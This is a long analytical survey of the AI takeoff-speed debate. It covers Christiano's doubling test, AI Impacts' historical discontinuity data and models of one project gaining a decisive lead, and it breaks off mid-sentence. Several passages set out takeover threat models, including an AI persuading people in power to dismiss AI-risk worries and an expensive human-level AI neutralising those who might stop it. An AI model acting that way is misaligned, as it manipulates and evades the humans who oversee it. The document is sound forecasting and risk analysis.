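In 2023 the LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gave an economic version of Alexander's point that steady progress in AI can have abrupt effects. If AI does a tiny share of the world's work, even very fast growth in that share hardly changes the total. By the time the change is visible, AI may be close to transforming everything.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the doubling comes earlier, when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3.

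| Years until the first 1-year doubling starts | Total output, AI tripling | Growth over the next year | Total output, AI quadrupling | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 | 2% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 7% | 1.01 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 20% | 1.03 | 9% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 50% | 1.13 | 33% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 1.50 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year, total output grows from 1.01 to 2 in the four years before the doubling, just short of doubling. If AI output quadruples every year, total output grows only from 1.00 to 1.5 in those four years, so the takeoff is clearly fast. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is AI output multiplying by about 2.97 a year. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2, so AI output that triples every year gives a slow takeoff.

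The two halves of the table describe very similar worlds. In both, growth goes from ordinary to 100 percent within about four years, and AI output never departs from its trend. A small difference in the rate decides whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast. Christiano had by then raised his probability of a fast takeoff, but he said that nearly all of that probability was on scenarios close to the boundary. A fast result on his test would therefore not imply the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected.

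The eight-year version is harder to pass in this model. If AI output triples every year, the first two-year doubling starts when total output is only 1.14, after eight years of almost no growth. To pass, AI output must multiply by no more than about 1.72 each year. So the two versions can give different results for the same takeoff, although Christiano had presented them as parallel.

He expected several things to make a real takeoff slower than the model implies:

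- People and AIs can produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that the difference between short tasks, which AI handles first, and long ones would by itself be enough for a clearly slow takeoff.
- AI research needs computers and large training runs as well as labour, so twice as many researchers would not produce twice as much progress. Researchers also duplicate one another's work.
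- AI was growing quickly in 2023 partly because investment was growing quickly, and investment is harder to multiply once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other factors could make takeoff faster. Few people work on AI research, but companies could assign a large share of their AIs to it. AI progress might then speed up once AIs do as much work as millions of people, long before they match the billions in the whole economy. Each additional AI added little economic value in 2023, but Christiano expected each one to add much more later, so the total value of AIs could grow faster than their number or ability.

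One commenter agreed that the value of combining people with AIs was a crux but thought it would be too small to matter. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole, and argued that a firm would therefore gain little by keeping people alongside much faster AIs.

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. He guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars in 2023 and growing two- to fourfold each year. Starting from $3 billion, AI output would match a $100 trillion world economy after about 15 years if it doubled annually, 9.5 if it tripled, or 7.5 if it quadrupled. If revenue reached tens of trillions before AI was transformative, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend on how much value one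 assigned to speculative investment in AI.

A weakness of the test is that its result depends on how output is counted. Before a takeoff, much of what AIs produce may be research whose value becomes clear only later. Christiano expected that some reasonable ways of counting this research would show a slow takeoff and others a fast one. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely if output were measured by imaginary alien accountants who value all activity on Earth by its future returns, but official statistics do not measure output that way.

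Public forecasts have been close to even. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) is a question on a forecasting website, and by April 2025 the 221 people who had answered it gave a slow takeoff a 57 percent chance. That September, the forecast for the eight-year version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), was 61 percent. It should be lower than the four-year forecast if the eight-year test is harder to pass, but only 45 people had answered. Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked about any four-year doubling before 2050, and the forecast in October 2025 was 43 percent. A slow takeoff requires such a doubling, so the 57 percent is consistent with this lower figure only if forecasters were allowing for a doubling after 2050 or leaving out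 futures in which growth never speeds up.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that economic growth was the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come when a dangerous system finishes training, or even years earlier. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. He thought anyone who used one to predict the timing of the other had to show that they would come at about the same time.

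He also argued that economic growth is a poor guide to takeoff however AI's abilities develop. If the important abilities arrive together, a classic fast takeoff is more likely, and growth will speed up only after people have lost control. If they arrive separately, the abilities needed to take power may come before or after the ones needed to speed up the economy.

AI might threaten human control before it speeds up economic growth. To automate much of the economy, an AI has to be cheaper than human workers, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very capable adviser. Growth also takes time, because companies have to design products, test them and build factories first. Seizing power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything. Kokotajlo thought it would be enough for the AI to persuade those in power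 to keep ignoring the few people worried about AI, especially if many respected figures were already calling them paranoid.

In other scenarios, people do the damage with weaker systems. A company that dismisses the risks might use AI to win the public argument about them. Persuasion tools might make it much harder for societies to reason about AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems secret, so the economy never benefits from them. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could speed up world growth.

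These scenarios support Kokotajlo's modest claim, that the order is uncertain, better than his further view that the point of no return will probably come first, because he did not estimate how likely each scenario was. A year later, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano argued that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, and so could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared.

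Kokotajlo also cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already too late for others to stop them from shaping the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. On Kokotajlo's reading, the equivalent of the colonial conquests would come before any noticeable growth.

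A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population rose from 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700, which is annual growth of 0.14 percent in the first period and 0.39 percent in the second. Even at the lower rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, while standard estimates are nearer 50-fold.

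Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, in which growth had reached 0.47 percent a year between 1300 and 1350. An observer could therefore have taken the growth before 1700 for recovery and noise. In the commenter's modern version of the episode, American output doubles in 15 years and then in 7, and everyone agrees that something new is happening only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo found this plausible and conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought. He also agreed that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the world as a whole, because growth should speed up there first.

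### Regulation and slow adoption

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to grow about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling.

His main reason was that technology does not limit how fast most of the economy grows. Developers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spent years getting permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses would face the same planning laws as human builders, and perfect machine translation would remove only one of the barriers to trade and migration. He argued that governments could already open their borders and allow more housing if they cared so much about doubling output. He thought cleverness brought no economic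 reward unless there was enough of it to get around the rules, as Bitcoin had.

A slow takeoff would therefore require an AI that could double the world economy in four years despite these obstacles. It would also require that no one, including the AI itself, build something much more powerful in that time. Yudkowsky suspected that any AI able to overcome the bureaucracy that quickly would already be dangerous enough to end the world.

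Christiano answered by listing things people could make more of: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Growth also does not require every industry to adopt AI. He put Google at about 1 percent of the American economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10 or 20 percent.

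Regulation is only one source of delay. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms have to reorganise to use them, at considerable cost, so output and productivity may fall at first. This is a stronger reason to expect delay than Yudkowsky's, because it would apply even if the government approved everything. But it depends on people doing the reorganising, and AI might eventually do that work too.

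The data from 2026 fit part of each account. Companies are spending heavily on AI, as Christiano expected, and growth remains ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected. Much of AI's current contribution to output comes from the spending itself, because building a data centre adds to output even if its AI never does useful work. According to Econbrowser, the net contribution to American output was smaller than the spending, because much of the equipment was imported.

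Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year "before doom". At that rate, output would double in a little over seven years. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. However, Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the world ended. Both men expected ordinary growth while AGI was still far off, so years of ordinary growth count against Christiano only if AGI turns out to have been close.

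### What to measure instead

Kokotajlo wanted to define a slow takeoff by the conditions people would face in the period leading up to the point of no return. He named five:

- AI systems cause smaller failures, from which people can learn, before any catastrophic one.
- The important systems differ from one another, and are not all adapted from the same trained model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about the risk.
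- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with many important things happening quickly.

He accepted that this list was harder to score than a doubling time, but he preferred a vague measure of the right thing to a precise measure of something else. To show that the two measures could give different results, he described a world in which all five conditions hold but new products take years to reach the market. AI research then accelerates so much that economic growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though people had plenty of warning.

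The test can also classify a takeoff as slow when people lose control of AI before economic growth speeds up. For example, a government could take over the country's largest computing centres and use them to train a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI would be too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise the people who might have stopped it. If its costs then fell gradually, output could double in four years before it doubled in one, which meets the test for a slow takeoff.

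One reader suggested adding foreseeability to the list, meaning that no AI gains a transformative ability while most influential people still think this is very unlikely to happen within the next year. Another proposed watching the share prices of AI companies, because investors can react to profits they expect. Kokotajlo thought these prices were a significantly better measure than world output, but still not a great one.

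## How often does technology advance in sudden jumps?

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff relies on the claim that, historically, a slightly worse version of a technology has nearly always come first and done almost as much. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, began searching the record of past technologies in 2015 for discontinuities, which are single advances that lift some measure far above its earlier trend. If these are rare across technology, anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think that AI is different. In 2018, while the search was still under way, Grace reviewed the reasons people had given.

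### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in sudden jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on some measure of progress. For the cotton gin, this could be the amount of cotton a worker cleaned per day or the cost of cleaning it. Which technologies they investigated depended heavily on what data they could find, and about fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

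At each new record, they extended the earlier trend as either a straight line or an exponential curve. They worked out how many years the new gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 a year and stands at 600, then reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once doesn't count as a jump.

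The group recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. Many of the jumps came from sparse or erratic data, where no curve could have predicted the next point well. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and the group called it robust if it did.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends, although her summary and the project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), give the total as 38. The project found 63 events that caused a jump of ten or more years of progress in at least one trend. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

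| Event | Date | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
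| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
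| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 events also departed from earlier trends, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable.

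Some of the ten jumps had little to do with better technology. The German army apparently built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell to get more range. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mostly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a large ship was a good idea, and it lost money for years. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if the trend is drawn that way, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13.

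The first transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Missiles followed the same pattern, since a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace noted that anyone who had plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted that jump. AI might likewise improve steadily at a job for years, then take it over suddenly once it meets the last requirement, but people tracking the right abilities would have some warning.

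Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a sign of more fast progress to come.

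### Nuclear weapons and chess programs

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or 2,250 times the previous best. That is just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years. The jump was sudden whatever the exact figure, which varies enormously with the assumed trend. A straight line through the same rounded numbers would make the jump equal to about three million years of progress.

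Grace pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that nuclear weapons are a separate precedent from the reactor in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Yudkowsky's analogy depends on a chain reaction, while the jump in weapons came mainly from atomic nuclei storing much more energy than chemical bonds.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. AI Impacts estimated that an early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough and favours conventional bombs, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive. The price of nuclear weapons also fell fast. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the bombs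 built during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including development, and that nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much by 1950.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for ways to improve them and there are many small improvements to find. The wider data fit this. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, but that is a very small sample, and they were also the hardest to measure.

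This supports Christiano's view that whatever people optimise tends to improve steadily. But value for money is a poor predictor of who wins a conflict. A dollar did not buy much more explosive power in 1945 than in 1940, yet by then one aircraft could destroy a city. There was also little time for the early investment that Christiano expects, because even physicists generally thought an atomic bomb impossible a few years before its first use.

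Chess programs improved much more evenly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them for decades by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's Elo rating rose in roughly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. A four-year jump in 2008 stood out, but part of it came from the association's switch to faster computers. Because the list uses standard hardware, it is a good record of ordinary progress but leaves out one-off machines such as Deep Blue. A project of that kind, with far more resources than its rivals, broke the trend in Go.

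AI Impacts examined only one other AI trend, the error rate in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of that trend. The trend before AlexNet covered just two years, so this is weak evidence either way.

### What is the base rate?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. This is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they may also have missed some jumps, because they often examined only part of a trend's history, had to leave out technologies without usable data, and used a test for robustness that excludes real jumps in noisy trends. Grace thought the data contained many small errors but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed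 more than three of the ten main events. She concluded that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

The chance of a jump also depends on whether it is measured against time or against progress. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which gives any one trend about a 1 percent chance of a jump in a given decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in the average trend. The takeoff dispute is about how AI will cross a particular range of ability, whenever that happens, so the 14 percent figure is more relevant, though it also comes from trends chosen for their jumps.

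The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection effect. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 plausibly had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, a base rate of 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, so he put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at about 10 percent. He raised this to 30 percent for AI but admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

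Sempere's sample is fairer, but he judged what counts as a jump more loosely. He counted the transistor as a probable big jump because of a design invented in 1959, but a commenter replied that the price of computing had kept falling at the same rate as before. A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, so Sempere's guess of a third was about right. The researcher also warned that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a broad field may contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare.

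Rohin Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. He put the chance in AI much lower because the disputed jump would have to happen at a particular point, when systems reach roughly human ability. He also expected fewer surprises in a field that many people had already been working on for sixty years.

Another reader questioned whether the exercise was useful, arguing that almost anything can look continuous given enough archives, hindsight and choice of measures. The reader suggested asking instead whether an advance was sudden for the people it affected, as large European ships were for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not tried to make sudden advances look gradual, and that radar was also sudden by this standard, since German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. The reader's question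 is closer to what matters in a takeoff, because progress that specialists watched for years can still surprise a government.

Readers also argued about jumps caused by spending. A project can leap ahead because somebody suddenly spends far more, as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One commenter thought such a leap should count separately from a leap in technology, since people can estimate how much more anyone could spend. The commenter imagined a secret American AI project that cost $1 trillion when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. AI developers were then increasing their computing power fast enough to cover this ten-thousandfold difference in slightly less than four years. Another commenter pointed out that several of AI Impacts' jumps had come from spending, and thought that Cotra, in forecasting transformative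 AI, had mostly assumed without argument that spending on AI would not jump.

The example shows a weakness in measuring jumps by years. In a field that grows tenfold a year, a project with ten thousand times as much computing power as its rivals would not count as a ten-year jump. AI progress could therefore look continuous by this measure even if one project had an enormous lead.

### Reasons why AGI might be an exception

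In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) expressed disappointment that years of argument about AI takeover had changed so few minds. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, she collected the arguments for a jump and said what would make each one convincing. The group had by then verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. The review called the base rate of such jumps extremely low and found no argument strong enough to outweigh it, though Grace suspected that she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed.

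Like Christiano, she answered the argument about humans and chimpanzees by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. She added that humans may owe their success more to sharing ideas than to individual intelligence. A related argument is that larger brains seem to bring outsized gains, so an AI with more hardware might suddenly become much more capable. She replied that if adding hardware worked so well, developers would be using enormous amounts of it before they reached AGI.

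On self-improvement, the review pointed out that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. Grace wanted a strong reason, or a quantitative model, to expect AI self-improvement to be different. Epoch AI and Forethought later made estimates using models of this kind, but their ranges include both acceleration and slowdown.

If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, discovering it might cause a jump. Grace replied in 2018 that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. This reply was weak because nobody had then compared how often simple and complicated inventions had led to jumps. In 2020 she still listed as an open question whether jumps come more often from new insights than from steady work on known methods.

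Another argument for a sudden jump is that software is easy to copy, so once one AGI exists, there could soon be millions. The review compared this to a new audio player, which can spread to every computer but replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore enlarge a jump but not cause one. The same reply applies to the argument that training an AGI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who can train one can immediately run many.

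New inventions also sometimes start high on a scale. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. Grace thought this happened only on unimportant scales. If AGI had a new ability that could transform the economy, that ability would also show up in an older, broader measure, such as how well people turn resources into profit, and jumps in such measures are rare.

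A jump might also come from AI's uneven skills. A machine can't replace a person until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than the person at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. Grace thought this argument had been answered, because people can usually use the machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. She conceded that this doesn't work for every skill, since a driver can't use a computer's speed while still doing the steering.

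Steady technical progress might also make usefulness jump when it crosses a threshold, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. Grace answered that manufacturers would spend more to reach such a threshold. If guns became a hundred times more valuable once their bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, manufacturers who could reach only 100 metres per second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. The better gun would then be far more expensive, so its value for money would hardly jump. This argument requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance. And, as with nuclear weapons, the enemy would still face a much faster bullet, regardless of its cost.

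Overtaking humans could itself be a threshold, since humans do most of the world's valuable work. Grace replied that people vary widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. She had not investigated whether AlphaZero's ability to learn several games was a jump. If it was a jump, and people had been trying hard to build that ability, she would consider a jump near AGI more likely.

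Rob Bensinger posted MIRI's first responses in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Yudkowsky thought the review had raised the level of the debate a lot but left many steps unexplained. He didn't see why humans' rapid success at science should be less striking just because evolution hadn't selected for scientific ability. He also found it hard to tell when Grace was using average rates of progress to learn how research turns effort into results, and when she was simply putting AI in a category and demanding strong proof that it was an exception.

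Nate Soares, who led MIRI, thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his view. He thought AIs able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but he didn't consider this the main disagreement. He expected people to build AIs in many ways, and some of these systems to improve very steeply as soon as they began to work, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. He thought one of them might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon. His example was AlphaZero, which learned much faster than the earlier program because its designers had taken that program apart and rebuilt it.

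Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean something like one system doing much better than the previous one. Soares was predicting a discontinuity after all by that definition. The historical data are relevant to his claim because they record how far each new design surpassed the best one before it.

MIRI did not publish a full rebuttal for several years. When a LessWrong user asked about this in 2019, Bensinger answered that its researchers had not had time. He offered what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people who don't understand nuclear physics argue in the early twentieth century about how powerful a nuclear bomb would be. One imagines a better kind of TNT and the other a small Sun. Bensinger was explaining why the two sides expected such different things, not using the bomb as a precedent for AI. People at MIRI thought AGI was more likely to be something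 new that depended on new insights, and some of them suspected that computers were already powerful enough to run it.

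## Can a continuous takeoff still be fast and give one project a decisive lead?

Researchers counted jumps in progress partly because they feared that a jump near AGI would let a single project take over the world. AI Impacts wrote in its 2018 review that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, though Grace thought a takeover was possible, but less likely, without one. Over the next two years, several writers questioned this link, arguing that progress can be smooth and still very fast, and that one project might pull far ahead without a jump. By "fast" they meant steep progress or a short calendar time, not that the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's doubling test.

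### Smooth progress can be quick

Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, defined a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows what people would have expected from past progress, with no project suddenly getting far ahead of the rest. His example was GANs, pairs of neural networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were almost photorealistic. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, so no project suddenly pulled far ahead during those four years.

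Barnett's definition depends on which past trend people extend. Someone who extended the growth of the 1700s would not have predicted the growth of the 1800s. Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, addressed this by asking whether growth switches to a new mode. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. On that curve the Industrial Revolution continues a single trend, even though it looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia. Martin called progress discontinuous only if it leaves such a curve.

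To compare the two cases, he adapted Bostrom's model of takeoff:

dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I²

Here, I is the AI's intelligence, c is the steady effort of the outside world, f(I) is the share of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself, and s is the strength of that self-improvement. In Bostrom's version, f jumps from 0 to 1 when AGI arrives. Martin replaced the jump with an S-shaped curve, so that AI contributes a little to its own improvement before AGI and more afterwards. He scaled the results to a world economy that doubles every 23 years. With a smooth f, output doubled in 9 years, then 4, then about 1. With a sudden f, output grew at the old rate until AGI arrived and was soon doubling in about a year.

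Martin called this use of the model irresponsible, and the settings were only the second set he had tried. The smoothness is also an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. But the model shows that speed and suddenness are separate settings. With s at 0.1, takeoff is much slower even if self-improvement begins fairly abruptly.

In both versions, I becomes infinite after a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) found that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each trip around the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

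A continuous takeoff can still be very short. Tom Davidson later modelled one in which AIs go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he wrote that the whole process could take less than a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though it has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre.

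Barnett doubted that Martin had found the main disagreement. He thought the two camps differed mostly over whether one project would outgrow the rest. Martin replied that this depended on the shape of the curve. If the curve was steep enough, a project with a realistic lead of a few months would seem to outsiders to explode out of nowhere, which Martin called a "practical discontinuity".

In June 2020 a writer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, proposed distinguishing between a break from the earlier trend, a steep rate of progress, and a short calendar time. A trend can be steep for decades without a break, and a takeoff can break from the trend early and still take decades.

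### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew another distinction, between "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath", in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). In a sudden emergence, AI systems matter little until one abruptly becomes extremely capable. In an explosive aftermath, AI very quickly reaches superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. According to Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, people who speak of a hard takeoff often leave unclear which they mean.

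The two claims rest on different arguments. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and the idea of a single missing insight, support sudden emergence. The argument for explosive progress afterward is that AIs would do the research that improves AI, creating a feedback loop.

Feedback doesn't explain why AGI would appear suddenly. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel pointed out that making better computer chips involves many jobs, from designing chips to building factories. If AIs take over these jobs a few at a time, research is automated gradually, and the feedback also builds up gradually. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems will exist.

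A sudden arrival also doesn't guarantee rapid growth afterwards. Martin and Eth (2021) used the example of a digital copy of a human brain in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. A copy that is 99 percent finished presumably has far less than 99 percent of the brain's ability, so working copies might appear suddenly. But the first one would be roughly a person on a computer, with no special knowledge of how to make itself smarter.

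Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, suggested that growth might take off once one AI contributed more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a lead might grow, but said an AI could hardly get that far ahead unless a jump had already happened.

He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 percent. He gave at least one chance in three that growth would eventually become radically faster, but less than 5 percent that the change would then take only about two years. He stressed that these figures were not robust. Some readers objected that he gave too little weight to arguments for a jump because nobody had written them up in detail. The objection is fair because an argument's merits don't depend on its length, but it is hard to give much weight to an argument that exists mostly in conversation.

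Martin and Eth summarised the main positions using similar distinctions:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback leads to an intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Growth afterwards | Keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings in between | Keeps accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months |
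| Many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes |

Christiano therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about the explosion and with Hanson about the spread of power.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

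He began with military history, saying that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 and that fighter planes from any year of the twentieth century would lose badly to those built 30 years later. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years should give the same advantage, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of about 4 months should be enough.

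If progress is 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a six-month lead equals 5 years of progress at the old pace. At 60 times the old pace it equals 30 years, and at 100 times it equals 50 years. Kokotajlo described a similar scenario, in which the leading companies stop publishing and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equated the six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace, which is three times too much. On his own assumptions, a six-month lead is decisive only near the upper end of Christiano's range.

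Commenters questioned the history too. One thought that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would run out of fuel before it could conquer Europe. The same commenter noted that the United States had roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo had no firm answer to the Afghanistan example.

Kokotajlo himself later found a mistake in his argument. He had assumed that a project which hoards its discoveries while using everyone else's will pull further ahead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that this is true of the project's lead in ideas but not of its lead in time. It compares two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind supplies most of the acceleration and pushes both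 cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

Public research helps every project. Suppose each project also makes private discoveries in proportion to the ideas it can use, and the leading project starts a year ahead. Once overall progress is ten times as fast, its lead is roughly as follows.

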